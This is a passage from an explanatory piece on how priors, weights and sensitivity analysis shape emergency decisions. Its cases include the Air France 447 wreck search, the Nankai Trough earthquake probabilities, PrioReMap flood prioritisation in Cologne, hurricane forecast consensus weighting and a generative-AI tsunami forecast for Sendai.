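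Stone and colleagues made four such updates, each starting from the result of the one before:

1. Aircraft and ships found no debris for almost six days. The team thought this so surprising that it assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for reasons nobody knew. That limited how far the failure could change the map.
2. Two ships listened for a month for the locator beacons on the flight recorders. The team assumed a 77% chance of detecting at least one beacon within 1,730 metres of a ship's path.
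3. In August 2009 a French research vessel scanned an area south of the last reported position with sonar. The team assumed a 90% chance of detection there.
4. In April and May 2010 two more teams scanned a much larger area, again with an assumed 90% chance of detection.

The 2010 search began in a rectangle recommended by oceanographers, who had traced debris and bodies back to a supposed crash site and called the rectangle a 95% confidence zone. In effect, the BEA gave the drift account a weight of 1 and the other two accounts a weight of 0. Stone and colleagues argue that not using a Bayesian approach that year delayed the discovery by up to a year. They are judging their own method, but the rectangle is a good example of how relying on a single account can delay a search.

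### If both beacons had failed

The 77% came from several assumptions. The team assumed that each of the two beacons had an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and that a working beacon within range had a 90% chance of being heard. The chance of hearing at least one was then 92% if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 72% if they survived or failed together. The team gave the independent case a weight of 25% and the other case 75%.

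According to Stone (2011), in *In Search of AF 447*, data from earlier crashes suggested that both beacons were very unlikely to fail. The team doubted this and drew an alternative map that ignored the beacon search. This map restored the probability that had been taken from the seabed along the planned flight path, where the ships had listened for the beacons. *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2019), written soon after the discovery, gives the chance that the searches up to 2010 would already have found the wreck as 58% on the main map, but only 29% if both beacons had failed.

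Both maps gave a high probability to the area near the centre of the circle. The 2011 search began there and found the wreckage on 3 April, after one week. The wreckage lay in a high-probability area of the alternative map, and the ships had passed over it in 2009 without detecting a signal. The BEA later recovered one flight recorder with its beacon still attached. When investigators connected that beacon to a fully charged battery, it produced no signal.

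Stone and colleagues now think they should have assigned a probability to each combination of beacon condition and location. Their figures imply a 16% chance that both beacons were dead. The calculation multiplied a point's weight by 0.23 for each search path that passed within range, so a point within range of two paths would have kept only about 5% of its original weight. But it should have kept at least 16%, because no number of passes could have detected dead beacons.

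The failed searches were also evidence about the beacons. The probability that all of them would miss the wreck was 71% if both beacons were dead, compared with 42% overall. By Bayes' rule, the failures raise the probability that both were dead from 16% to roughly 27%. A combined calculation would have given the BEA one map that accounted for this, instead of two maps with no stated probability for either.

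### Evidence in the wrong place

Stone and colleagues also reconsidered their use of drift, which they had treated as a third account of where the aircraft might have fallen. They now think it would have been better to combine the other two distributions with equal weight, then multiply by the drift likelihood, which is how probable the bodies' positions would be for each possible crash site. The bodies would have drifted from the crash site whether the aircraft had dived steeply or flown on for several minutes, so their positions were evidence about both accounts.

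The two treatments can give quite different answers. Suppose there are only two possible areas, A and B. The flight evidence gives A 60% and B 40%, and the bodies are four times as likely to have come from B. If the drift evidence is converted into a distribution of 20% for A and 80% for B and averaged in with a weight of 30%, A falls to 48%. If it is multiplied in as a likelihood, A falls to 27%. Multiplication might not have brought the searchers closer to the wreck, because the estimates of the ocean currents were poor and the rectangle based on them did not contain it. The team would have had to account for those errors in the likelihood.

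Even the weight given to drift is unclear. The 2014 article gives it 30% of the prior. The earlier paper describes an extra step, after the surface search, in which the team mixed 30% of the updated map with 70% of the two flight-based distributions, which would have left drift with about 9%. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, Stone (2014) agrees with a fellow statistician that Bayesian analysis needs careful use, but maintains that such a search needs it to incorporate the necessary subjective judgements. One successful search cannot show that these judgements were the best ones.

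The BEA had asked only for a probability map, so the team did not supply a search plan. A plan also has to account for how well the equipment works in each place. If a steep ridge has a 15% chance of holding the wreck but sonar detects only 10% of wrecks there, a day on the ridge has a 1.5% chance of success. A day on a flat area with a 10% chance of holding the wreck and 90% detection has a 9% chance of success, so the searchers should start with the flat area, even though it is less likely to hold the wreck. The map was advisory, and the BEA still had to decide where to send its vehicles.

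### Two probabilities for one earthquake

Sometimes the choice of model changes the answer more than any adjustment within a model. The Nankai Trough, an undersea trench off Japan's Pacific coast, has produced at least nine great earthquakes since 684, the last in 1946. The government's Earthquake Research Committee publishes the chance of another earthquake of magnitude 8 to 9 there within 30 years, which it put at about 80% at the start of 2025. On 26 September 2025 it replaced this figure with two ranges, one of about 60% to 90% or more and the other of 20% to 50%.

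The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), the official summary of the revision, explains that the old figure came from a time-predictable model. In this model, strain builds up steadily and a larger earthquake releases more of it, so the next one takes longer to arrive. The committee judged the size of past earthquakes by how far they had lifted the harbour of Murotsu, in Kochi Prefecture. From this it estimated that the next earthquake would come 88.2 years after 1946, allowing for some variation around that date.

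The committee uses a different model, the Brownian passage time (BPT) model, for most other offshore earthquakes. In this model, strain builds up irregularly until it reaches a limit, and every earthquake releases the same amount. The model needs only the dates of past earthquakes. The six since 1361 were 117 years apart on average. By January 2025, 79 years had passed since the last one, which is close to 88 but well short of 117. That largely explains why this model gives only 20% to 50%.

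According to Science Japan's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), critics said the 80% calculation ignored errors in the harbour data and used a model applied to this trough alone, which may have inflated the figure. When the committee went back to the historical documents, it found large uncertainties. It now estimates the uplift at 1.83 metres in 1707, with a standard deviation of 0.51 metres, and at 1.02 metres in 1946, with a standard deviation of 0.06 metres.

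A rough calculation shows how much the date depends on the measurement of the 1707 uplift. If the 1707 earthquake lifted the harbour by 1.83 metres, that uplift was used up at 12.4 millimetres a year over the 147 years before the next earthquake. At that rate, the 1.02 metres of uplift from 1946 would last 82 years, until 2028. That date would be about 2060 if the 1707 uplift was one standard deviation smaller, and about 2010 if it was one standard deviation larger.

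*Slip-size-dependent Brownian passage time model with slip-size uncertainties*, a conference abstract, also criticises the time-predictable model for ignoring random noise in the intervals between earthquakes. The committee replaced that model with the one named in the abstract's title, which combines the two approaches. It keeps the harbour data but allows for errors in them, and it lets strain build up irregularly. This model gives the range of 60% to 90% or more.

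The choice of past earthquakes matters too, even in the simpler model:

| Earthquakes counted | Average interval |
|---|---|
| All nine since 684 | 158 years |
| All since 684 except 1605 | 180 years |
| All since 1361 | 117 years |
| All since 1361 except 1605 | 146 years |
| The last three | 119 years |

The committee used all the earthquakes since 1361 because it thinks the record is complete from then on. In 2013 the BPT model gave probabilities from 6% to 30%, depending on which earthquakes the committee counted, according to Kenji Satake in *地震学的視点で捉える南海トラフ地震の臨時情報と防災対策のこれから* (2026), a Seismological Society of Japan collection on earthquake information and preparedness.

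The gap between the two ranges therefore reflects sensitivity to the choice of model and data as well as to priors. Both calculations used priors, which, according to the official summary, help keep estimates stable when there are few data. Each range is a 70% credible interval, so there is a 70% chance that the probability lies inside it, but only if the model and its priors are right. An analyst who varied only the priors in one model could easily have missed the other range.

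### Why the committee kept them apart

The committee divides offshore earthquakes into three classes by their 30-year probability, and the top class starts at 26%. It put both results in that class, although the 20% to 50% range starts below 26%. The class may be all a city needs to decide whether to hold drills or strengthen its schools, but it is less helpful for an expensive project. Suppose a port could spend $55 million on a barrier that would save $100 million if the earthquake came within 30 years. Leaving aside interest, the action threshold is 55%, so the port should build the barrier under one model but not the other. If an evacuation tower costs a tenth of what it would save, the port should build it under both models.

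The committee did not merge the ranges because it had no scientific grounds for preferring either model, and no agreed basis for weighting them to produce a single probability. A draft of the evaluation from the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion states the principle that the report should list differing interpretations side by side. Science Japan warns against reading the two ranges as "20% to 90% or more". Such a range would hide the fact that the results come from different assumptions.

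It did, however, recommend that local governments mainly tell residents that the earthquake is in the top class. If local governments need a number, it advised them to emphasise the higher range, on the principle of acting when in doubt. This advice depends on a judgement about which mistake would be worse, which the science does not settle. The committee had shown a similar preference less openly in its earlier figures. From 2013 it calculated probabilities with both models, but put the lower ones in the explanatory notes and updated only the higher one each year.

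Local leaders were unhappy about being given two figures. Takashi Namba, the mayor of Shizuoka, called them "extremely confusing" and asked the government for a clearer explanation, Tokyo Weekender reported. Tatsuya Ito, the mayor of Tokoname, feared that the wider range would make people less careful about preparing. A Kochi official expected to focus on the higher figure. These reactions came in the first few days and don't show whether residents prepared any less. A single number would have been easier to explain, but it would not have shown the mayors that the estimate depended on how far a harbour rose in 1707.

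### Three ways to vary a prior

The simplest method is to repeat the calculation with a few named alternative priors, each of which someone would defend. The hydrologists' 1% and 3% are examples, as are the five sets of Nankai earthquakes. Officials can follow such a comparison and ask who holds each view. But the analyst chooses the alternatives, and may choose ones too similar to show how uncertain the result is.

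Robust Bayesian analysis considers every prior in an agreed range. Suppose everyone involved accepts that the town's prior lies between 0.5% and 4%. After the gauge reading, the posterior lies between 2.0% and 14.3%. That range includes the 5% threshold, so the reading alone does not determine whether to evacuate. The decision depends on the prior unless the likelihood ratio is above about 10.5, which would justify evacuating under every prior in the range, or below about 1.26, which would justify staying.

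For a yes-or-no event, checking the two ends of the range is enough. For a map, the range has to be a set of maps, such as every map made by moving up to 10% of the main map's probability elsewhere in the circle. In either case, the range can be too wide to show which action is better, and the official then needs another rule. One option is to choose the action with the lowest worst-case average cost. Staying could cost the town as much as $5.7 million on average, while evacuating costs $2 million, so this rule would favour evacuating. The Japanese committee's advice to act when in doubt is similarly cautious.

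The last method raises the prior to a power and rescales it so the probabilities still add up to 1. A power above 1 strengthens the prior by increasing its high values relative to its low ones. A power between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a power of 0 makes it flat. For the past-crash distribution in the Air France search, a power of 0.5 would widen the standard deviation from 8 to 11.3 nautical miles and reduce the probability within 10 nautical miles from 54% to 32%. A power of 2 would instead raise that probability from 54% to 79%. Analysts can often do this by reweighting points they have already simulated instead of rerunning the whole model.

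In the town example, the method raises the prior odds to a power. The 2% prior no longer justifies evacuating once the power exceeds about 1.11, so strengthening the prior fairly slightly reverses the decision. Weakening the prior is harder to interpret because it moves the probability of a flood toward 50%, and people who are unsure about the flood record don't think that half of such days end in a flood. The method therefore suits maps and continuous quantities better than rare events. Analysts can also raise the likelihood to a power. If the answer changes much more when they vary the prior than when they vary the likelihood, it depends mainly on what they assumed before seeing the evidence.

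### When data overwhelm the prior

With enough independent evidence, people who start from different priors reach nearly the same answer. After one gauge reading, the hydrologists' probabilities are 3.9% and 11%. After two independent readings, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, they are 14% and 33%, and both hydrologists would now evacuate. After five such readings, they are 91% and 97%. But readings from one river in one storm are seldom independent, just as the Nevada seismometers' readings were not independent because they shared a faulty link.

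Past events can also correct the prior itself. Suppose one hydrologist's opinion carries as much weight as a record of 100 similar days with one flood, and another's as much as 100 days with five floods. If the town then sees 30 such days without a flood, their estimates are

(1 + 0) ÷ (100 + 30) = 0.8%, and (5 + 0) ÷ (100 + 30) = 3.8%

These estimates lie on either side of the 1.3% break-even prior, so the new record has not settled the disagreement. The record also doesn't show that floods are rare. If the true chance were 2%, the town would still have a 55% chance of seeing none in 30 days. After 3,000 days with 60 floods, the estimates would be 2.0% and 2.1%, and the original opinions would hardly matter. But with ten such days a year, that record would take 300 years to collect. By then the town would probably have rebuilt its levee and the climate would have changed, so data from the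 early years might no longer apply.

Rare emergencies seldom provide enough data to outweigh the prior. The Nankai calculation uses five intervals between earthquakes since 1361, and the committee knows the uplift at the start of only two of them. Analysts can borrow cases from elsewhere, as the Air France team did with nine earlier crashes, but someone has to judge whether those cases are similar enough.

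No amount of data can correct a prior of exactly zero. Stone and colleagues gave no probability to any place outside the 40-mile circle. If the BEA had miscalculated and the wreck had been 45 miles from the circle's center, every failed search would only have moved probability from one part of the circle to another. Unless planners are certain that a location is impossible, they should give it a small probability, so that repeated failures elsewhere can eventually lead them to search there.

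## How much can the choice of weights change the answer?

Most systems that combine several models, experts or kinds of harm contain weights, like those the Air France team gave to its three accounts of the crash. Some weights express beliefs, such as how far someone trusts a flood model. These need testing against evidence, because the results from enough floods can show that the trust was misplaced. Other weights express values, such as how much an injury counts compared with a death. Evidence from floods can't prove these wrong, so they need to be decided by someone who has the authority to set them and must answer for the choice.

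The choice of weights can reverse a decision. Suppose three models give a riverside town a 2%, a 4% and a 12% chance of a damaging flood. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 6%, so the town evacuates because the forecast is above its 5% threshold for evacuation. If a forecaster cuts the third model's weight to 20% and gives the others 40% each, the forecast falls to 4.8% and the town does not evacuate. The forecast reaches 5% when the third model's weight is about 22% and the other two share the rest equally.

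The town would also stay if it kept the equal weights but counted a flood's losses as $30 million instead of $40 million, perhaps because the council left out damage to holiday homes. That would raise the threshold to 6.7%. The models' past forecasts could help settle a dispute over the third model, but not one over whether to count the holiday homes.

### Which districts need help first

In *A Method for Rapid Area Prioritisation in Flood Disaster Response*, Schneider, Halekotte and colleagues (2025) describe PrioReMap, which ranks the parts of a flooded city by how urgently people there may need help. They tried it on a simulated 500-year flood in Cologne.

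At its centre is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link variables that affect one another. Each variable that depends on others has a table giving the probability of its possible states for every combination of theirs. The method works as follows:

1. It divides the city into 3,740 hexagons, each about 420 metres across.
2. For each hexagon, software lays the flood map over a street map. It counts the flooded buildings, checks for a flooded care facility, measures how much of the hexagon and its neighbours is still dry, and looks for an open road to somewhere safe.
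3. The network combines the last two items into a single rating of access to dry ground. A table of 96 probabilities then turns buildings, care facilities and access into the chances that the risk of people needing assistance is high, medium, low or none.
4. A formula turns those four chances into a score between 0 and 1.
5. A clustering method called k-means sorts the scores above zero into three groups, so that each score lies close to its group's average. The groups become the classes "high priority", "priority" and "exposed". Hexagons that score zero are "safe".

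The formula in the fourth step is

score = 1 × P(high) + 0.66 × P(medium) + 0.33 × P(low) + 0 × P(none)

A hexagon with a 50% chance of high risk, 30% of medium and 20% of low therefore scores 0.5 + 0.198 + 0.066, or 0.764. In the Cologne test, 202 hexagons were rated as high priority, 536 as priority, 333 as exposed and the other 2,669 as safe.

### When two areas change places

Schneider and colleagues show why a ranking needs weights with a small example that has only three levels of risk. One area, here called A, has about an 84% chance of high risk and a 16% chance of low risk. Area B has a 75% chance of high risk and a 25% chance of medium risk. Area A is more likely to be in the worst state, but B is certain to be at medium risk or worse. Which should the boats reach first? With high risk at 1, the scores depend on the other two weights:

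| Weight on medium | Weight on low | Score of A | Score of B | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.80 | A |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.875 | B |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.893 | 0.875 | A |
| 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.893 | 0.915 | B |

This is a rank reversal: the order changes although nothing about the flood has changed. Setting the two scores equal gives the point at which it happens:

break-even weight on medium = 0.36 + 0.64 × weight on low

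If the low weight is 0, area B moves ahead once the medium weight passes 0.36. If the low weight is 0.33, as in the full method, B moves ahead at about 0.57. The published medium weight of 0.66 puts B ahead in both cases, though it is not far above the second threshold.

Such reversals can't happen for many pairs of areas. In the same example, two other areas each have about an 80% chance of high risk, but the remaining 20% is medium risk in one and low risk in the other. The area with the chance of medium risk ranks higher under any weights that count medium above low. The exact weights matter only when each area is worse than the other in some respect.

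Schneider and colleagues say that users can easily adjust the weights to their own preferences, but they report Cologne test results for only one set, so it is unknown how many of the 202 high-priority hexagons would lose that status under another. They chose 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1 to space the four levels equally, which implies that moving from no risk to low risk is as serious as moving from medium to high. But they also write that low risk is much more serious than none and may require immediate action, which seems to call for a larger gap between the first two weights.

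The weights are hard to defend or criticize because they mix facts and values. Suppose ten people need rescuing in a typical high-risk hexagon and two in a medium-risk one. If every rescue counts the same, the weight on medium should be 0.2, and area A should come first. An agency could use records from past floods to correct the figures of ten and two, but not to decide whether rescuing a child should count for more than rescuing an adult. It could separate the facts from the values by estimating the likely harm at each risk level before deciding how much each kind of harm should count.

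### Judgements outside the four weights

Some of PrioReMap's most important value judgements lie outside the weights. If a hexagon contains a flooded care facility, the network sets its chance of high risk at 100%, regardless of its other features. Nine hexagons in Cologne reached the maximum score this way. Another 23 reached it because they were completely flooded, had more than 203 flooded buildings and had no way out. An official who objected to ranking these two groups equally could not separate them by changing the weights, because a hexagon with a 100% chance of high risk always scores 1. Putting care-home residents first may well be right, but the rule is in a table of probabilities, so it looks like an estimate rather than a value judgement.

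The classes also depend on the flood. A hexagon counts as having a high density of flooded buildings if it is in the top 10% of affected hexagons, which in Cologne meant more than 203 buildings. In a smaller flood the cut-off would be lower. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that these cut-offs influence the results, and note that an agency can raise them to get fewer high-priority areas.

The k-means step has a similar effect. Suppose five flooded areas score 0.10, 0.20, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.70. The best division into three groups leaves the 0.70 area alone at the top. If the water then reaches two more areas that score 1.00, those two form the top group and the 0.70 area moves down to the middle one, although its residents are in as much danger as before. Grouping areas relative to one another is reasonable for a commander with a fixed number of boats, who needs to know where to send them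 first. It would mislead anyone who read "high priority" as a fixed level of danger, for example in a rule that triggers an evacuation.

Schneider and colleagues mean for agencies to build the model with several experts before a flood, when there is time to argue. The experts can supply the probabilities, but a city council, or an official it appoints, should approve the weights and the care-home rule. The method also lets users change their priorities during a flood, so the council would have to specify in advance who may do so.

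### Weights learned from past storms

Hurricane forecasters have a better way to choose belief weights, because they can test their models against each new storm. The US National Hurricane Center combines models into the consensus aids introduced earlier. According to *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024), the most accurate operational models are usually combinations of this kind, and most of these combinations are simple averages.

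A simple average gives every member the same weight. The centre's corrected consensus aid, HCCA, learns its weights from past forecasts and is designed to remove each member's typical error. *A Description of the Real-Time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)* reports that in 2015 HCCA gave the largest average weights for storm tracks to the European model and to the average of the American GFS ensemble. The weights for intensity varied more. Simon and Penny (2017) report in *An evaluation of the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)* that the Florida State SuperEnsemble (FSSE) also learns unequal weights from a training period.

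Figures from Cangialosi and colleagues show how the two weighted aids compared with TVCA, the simple average, in the Atlantic in 2025. The table gives the average track error in nautical miles:

| Hours ahead | TVCA (equal weights) | HCCA | FSSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 36.2 | 31.3 | 35.0 |
| 48 | 60.1 | 52.5 | 58.5 |
| 72 | 98.8 | 87.4 | 95.7 |
| 96 | 139.6 | 118.4 | 145.9 |
| 120 | 189.7 | 162.4 | 229.3 |

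HCCA beat the simple average at every lead time, by about 14% at five days. FSSE did slightly better than the simple average up to three days ahead but 21% worse at five days. Over the three seasons from 2023 to 2025, these aids were the best track models, and the simple average was slightly ahead of the others at the longer lead times. So learning from past performance helped in one season but gave no clear advantage over three. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because HCCA corrects for bias and uses a different list of models.

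The results for storm intensity vary just as much from season to season. In the Atlantic in 2025, HCCA and an equally weighted intensity aid were within 0.7 knots of each other at every lead time. Local 10 reported that in 2026, up to 6 September, HCCA had outperformed the other common intensity models across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It takes several seasons of results to tell whether a weighting scheme works, just as it does for a model.

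### When equal weights do better

Equal weights can beat learned ones because a short record gives poor estimates of which model is better. Suppose two models make independent errors, and the second model's average squared error is 50% larger than the first's. The best weights are then 60% and 40%. Equal weights would make the combined squared error only about 4% larger than the best weights would, so knowing the best weights would help little.

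Poorly chosen weights can increase the error by more than the best weights would reduce it. If the errors follow a bell curve and a forecaster has ten past cases, the worse model has about a 27% chance of looking better. Giving the worse model 60% of the weight would make the squared error about 17% larger than it would be with the best weights. With 100 independent cases, the chance of picking the wrong model falls to about 2%. Cangialosi and colleagues had only 59 cases for the five-day comparison in 2025, and many came from the same storms, so they amount to far fewer than 59 independent tests.

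This argument holds only if someone has already excluded the bad models. If the second model's squared error were nine times the first's, the equal average would have two and a half times the squared error of the first model alone. The hurricane centre therefore reviews every year which models to include in its averages.

The problem is worse for new models. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists Google DeepMind's model as a member of the simple track average but not of HCCA, and gives no reason. A simple average can include a promising model immediately, whereas a learned scheme needs a series of the model's past forecasts before it can set a weight. If the developers then release a new version, some of those forecasts will have come from the old one.

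An equal-weight average also depends on which models are included. In the town's example, adding a near-copy of the first model would lower the average from 6% to 5%, the action threshold, without adding much evidence. The HCCA list includes both the American global model and the average of its ensemble, as well as two versions of one regional hurricane model. The simple track average includes only one from each pair. An agency that uses equal weights should therefore assign them to families of related models rather than to individual models.

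### Experts who sit a test

Volcanologists seldom have even a short record of forecasts to compare, but they can still give some experts more weight than others, using a method devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know, for example about how past eruptions developed. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, and should be 90% sure that the true value lies between the low and high estimates.

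The method scores two qualities. Calibration measures how well the true values fit the stated ranges, and information measures how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score

and falls to zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The information score discourages experts from protecting themselves with ranges so wide that they are useless.

An expert's calibration score usually affects the weight more than the information score does. Suppose two volcanologists each answer 20 questions, and about 18 of the true values should fall inside each expert's ranges. The first expert's ranges contain 17, while the second's, which are narrower, contain only 12. If the true values are spread fairly evenly around the middle estimates, Cooke's formula gives calibration scores of about 0.83 and 0.006. Even if the second expert's information score is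 twice as high, the first gets nearly 99% of the weight. A reasonable-looking test can therefore make the combined forecast depend almost entirely on one person, which analysts should know before they give the results to a governor.

The best-known volcanic case is the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in 1995. The British scientist Willy Aspinall used Cooke's method there to combine the judgements of the scientists advising the authorities. The method gave the group a reason other than seniority or a confident manner to give some scientists' judgements more weight than others.

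The main weakness of weighting experts by their answers to test questions is that an expert who does well on those may not be as good at the question that matters, such as whether a lava dome will collapse this month. Researchers can set the weights with half of the test questions and check them on the other half, but this shows only whether skill carries over between test questions, not whether it extends to the forecast itself. When there are few good test questions, equal weights are a reasonable starting point.

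### The cost-loss ratio as a weight

The cost-loss ratio is a value weight, though many people mistake it for a technical setting. If the riverside town evacuates and no flood comes, it wastes $2 million. If it stays and the flood comes, it loses $38 million more than an evacuation would have cost. A threshold of 5% therefore treats one missed flood as equal to 19 needless evacuations. These amounts depend partly on facts, such as the price of buses, and partly on judgments about whose losses count and how much a life is worth, as in the calculation for Vesuvius.

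Because users have different ratios, a forecast can be valuable to one and harmful to another. Relative economic value measures this:

relative economic value = (cost without the forecast − cost with it) ÷ (cost without it − cost with a perfect forecast)

A value of 1 means that the forecast is as good as a perfect one, and 0 means that it saves nothing. A negative value means that acting on the forecast costs more than ignoring it.

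The town's gauge gave 212 warnings in 1,000 days and caught 16 of the 20 floods. Suppose every user spends $2 million acting on each warning, but their losses in a flood differ. Without the gauge, a user would either always act or never act, whichever is cheaper.

| Loss in a flood | Cost-loss ratio | Value of following every warning |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 0.5% | −0.01 |
| $100 million | 2% | 0.60 |
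| $40 million | 5% | 0.28 |
| $10 million | 20% | −1.65 |

The user with the most to lose should protect itself every day, because the four floods that come without a warning do too much damage. The user with the least to lose should ignore the gauge. If a supplier advertised only the 0.60, that figure would be true for only one kind of user.

### A tsunami forecast for different users

*Real-time probabilistic tsunami forecasting via generative AI* (Oishi, Furumura and Imamura, 2026) uses this measure to test GenTEW, a system that forecasts how far a tsunami will flood the land. GenTEW starts from random noise and turns it, step by step, into a flood map that fits the readings from offshore wave sensors. It repeats this with different noise and slightly altered readings to produce an ensemble of 51 maps of coastal Sendai, in north-eastern Japan, in about 38 seconds.

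They ran it on readings from the great earthquake of 2011. At 25 minutes after the earthquake, roughly 35 minutes before the wave reached Sendai, it gave four primary schools chances of 98%, 86%, 59% and 14% of flooding at least two metres deep. The first three were severely damaged, and the fourth was not severely flooded. Using this same forecast, a city with a cost-loss ratio of 10% would have evacuated all four schools, and a city with a ratio of 50% would have evacuated the first three. With a ratio of 70%, it would have evacuated only the first two, leaving children in the third.

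Oishi and colleagues then compared several forecasts across the whole range of ratios, using 200 simulated tsunamis. GenTEW's value was consistently high. A fixed hazard map, based on the area flooded in 2011, had limited value because it marked too much land as flooded in most cases and still missed some flooded areas. A simpler version of GenTEW, whose maps varied almost entirely because of the random noise, was overconfident because the maps resembled one another more closely than their errors justified. This poor calibration reduced its value somewhat at the low ratios that apply to a city protecting lives, where misses account for most of the loss.

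The test has a serious limitation for those users. Oishi and colleagues counted a place as flooded only if its probability was at least 50%, whatever the ratio. A city with a ratio of 5% should act at 5%, so the test measured what it would gain from a map suited to a city with a ratio of 50%. It might gain more from using the probabilities themselves, or less if the low ones are poorly calibrated. The comparison forecast, an average map from the training data, used the same 50% cutoff. At very low ratios, evacuating the whole coast might have cost less than following either map.

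One of the accuracy measures, calibration, also contains a value weight. Oishi and colleagues checked it by comparing the spread of the maps with their error, but only on ground that actually flooded in each test. This scoring, which they call "safety-first", gives false alarms a weight of zero, so a system that also predicted flooding in dry districts would score no worse. The good calibration result therefore does not show that a 14% chance of flooding at a school that stayed dry was about right. The economic value does count false alarms.

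The training data also contains a belief weight. Giant earthquakes are much rarer than moderate ones, but Oishi and colleagues selected simulated earthquakes as evenly as they could across the range of magnitudes, so that the system would have enough giant ones to learn from. Suppose this made severe floods ten times as common in the training data, relative to lesser ones, as they are in reality. A system that learned the data perfectly would then give odds of severe flooding that are ten times too high. Correcting the odds would lower the 98% at the first school to 83% and the 14% at the fourth to 1.6%, which is low enough for a city with a 10% threshold to leave that school open. The 200 test cases came from the same balanced set, so they could not have exposed the problem. Seismologists could estimate how often earthquakes of each size occur and reweight the scenarios to match.

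## How should sensitivity be tested and reported?

Most emergency decisions depend on several chosen numbers. The riverside town needs a prior, a likelihood ratio for its gauge reading and an action threshold, and reasonable people could disagree about all three. Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's inputs to see how its output changes, and in an emergency the output to watch is the recommended action. For a town that should evacuate at 5%, a change in the forecast from 4.8% to 5.2% reverses the recommendation, while a change from 20% to 40% does not affect it.

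### Testing the town's decision

An agency can look for such reversals in five steps:

1. List every input that somebody chose, including thresholds and weights.
2. Give each input a range, and write down the reason for it before seeing any results.
3. Vary the inputs together, so that the test covers combinations of values.
4. Record the recommended action for every combination, as well as the probability.
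5. Find out which inputs the action depends on, and what a wrong choice would cost.

The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual for officials who prepare EU policies, gives a similar procedure for simulation models. It tells officials to consult experts, and stakeholders where appropriate, when listing the uncertain inputs.

The two hydrologists' estimates put the town's prior between 1% and 3%. Suppose the gauge's false alarm rate, so far taken as 20%, could be between 16% and 27%, which puts the likelihood ratio between 3 and 5. The 5% threshold assumes a loss of $40 million. It would be 4% if the loss were $50 million and 8% if it were $25 million. Three values for each of the three inputs make 27 combinations. The table gives the probability of a flood for each prior and likelihood ratio, and the last column shows at how many of the three thresholds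 the town would evacuate.

| Prior | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 5 | Evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 1 of 9 |
| 2% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7 of 9 |
| 3% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 9 of 9 |

The rule results in evacuation in 17 of the 27 settings. Changing the likelihood ratio or the threshold affects this count much less than changing the prior. Likelihood ratios of 3, 4 and 5 lead to evacuation in 5, 5 and 7 of the 9 settings at each value, and thresholds of 4%, 5% and 8% do so in 7, 6 and 4 of 9.

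The prior matters most here because its range is the widest. The town should evacuate when

prior odds × likelihood ratio ÷ odds at the threshold > 1

and from one end of its range to the other, the prior changes the left-hand side by a factor of about 3.1, the threshold by 2.1 and the likelihood ratio by 1.7. If the gauge's record were so short that its ratio could be 1.5, 4 or 10, the counts would be 1, 5 and 9 by likelihood ratio and only 3, 5 and 7 by prior. An analyst can therefore make any input look unimportant by giving it a narrow range, which is why the reasons should be on paper before the results are.

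The table also shows which inputs are worth debating. If the council has already settled on 5%, nine settings remain. The town should stay in all three with a 1% prior and evacuate in all six with a higher one. Only the prior changes the decision in these settings, so nobody needs to refine the gauge's likelihood ratio.

The count of 17 out of 27 depends on which values the analyst put in the table, so it should not be read as a 63% chance that evacuating is right. Adding a prior of 0.5% would change the count to 17 of 36, or 47%, and adding 4% instead would change it to 26 of 36, or 72%, even though nothing about the river had changed. The count also doesn't reflect how much each mistake would cost. On average, leaving costs the town $1.3 million more than staying in the setting least favourable to evacuation, and staying costs $4.7 million more than leaving in the most favourable one.

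### What changing one input at a time misses

Many analysts would have tested far fewer settings, changing one input at a time from the central values (2%, 4 and 5%) and resetting it before changing the next. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of methods for valuing investments, this is still the simplest and most common kind of sensitivity analysis. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) examined published papers in several fields. Of the 43 in earth science, 13 changed one input at a time, 11 varied inputs together, and many of the rest used another kind of method or left their method unclear.

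For the town, the one-at-a-time method covers 7 of the 27 settings. In those 7, a 1% prior or an 8% threshold reverses the decision, but changing the likelihood ratio does not. It would be wrong to conclude that the ratio makes no difference, because with an 8% threshold the town should stay if the ratio is 4 and leave if it is 5.

Two changes can also reverse a decision together when neither would do so alone. Suppose 15% of the loss would happen even after an evacuation, because some people and property remain. That raises the threshold from 5% to 5.9%, still below the forecast of 7.5%. Cutting the likelihood ratio to 3 instead lowers the forecast to 5.8%, still above the original threshold. With both changes, the 5.8% forecast is below the 5.9% threshold, so the town should stay. Analysts call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

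Interactions are common in the networks of linked probabilities that tools such as PrioReMap use. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives a small medical example with two tests for a disease. Changing the probability of a positive result on either test alone hardly affects the probability of disease, but raising both increases it steeply.

Changing one input at a time misses more as the number of inputs grows, because it never tests cases where several inputs are extreme together. With 12 inputs, it explores less than a thousandth of the possible combinations, according to *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020). It is still an easy way to find programming errors, since only one input has changed when the output looks odd. It is also enough when the effects of the inputs simply add up, but few emergency decisions work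 that way, because a threshold can turn a small change in probability into a completely different action.

### Morris screening and Sobol indices

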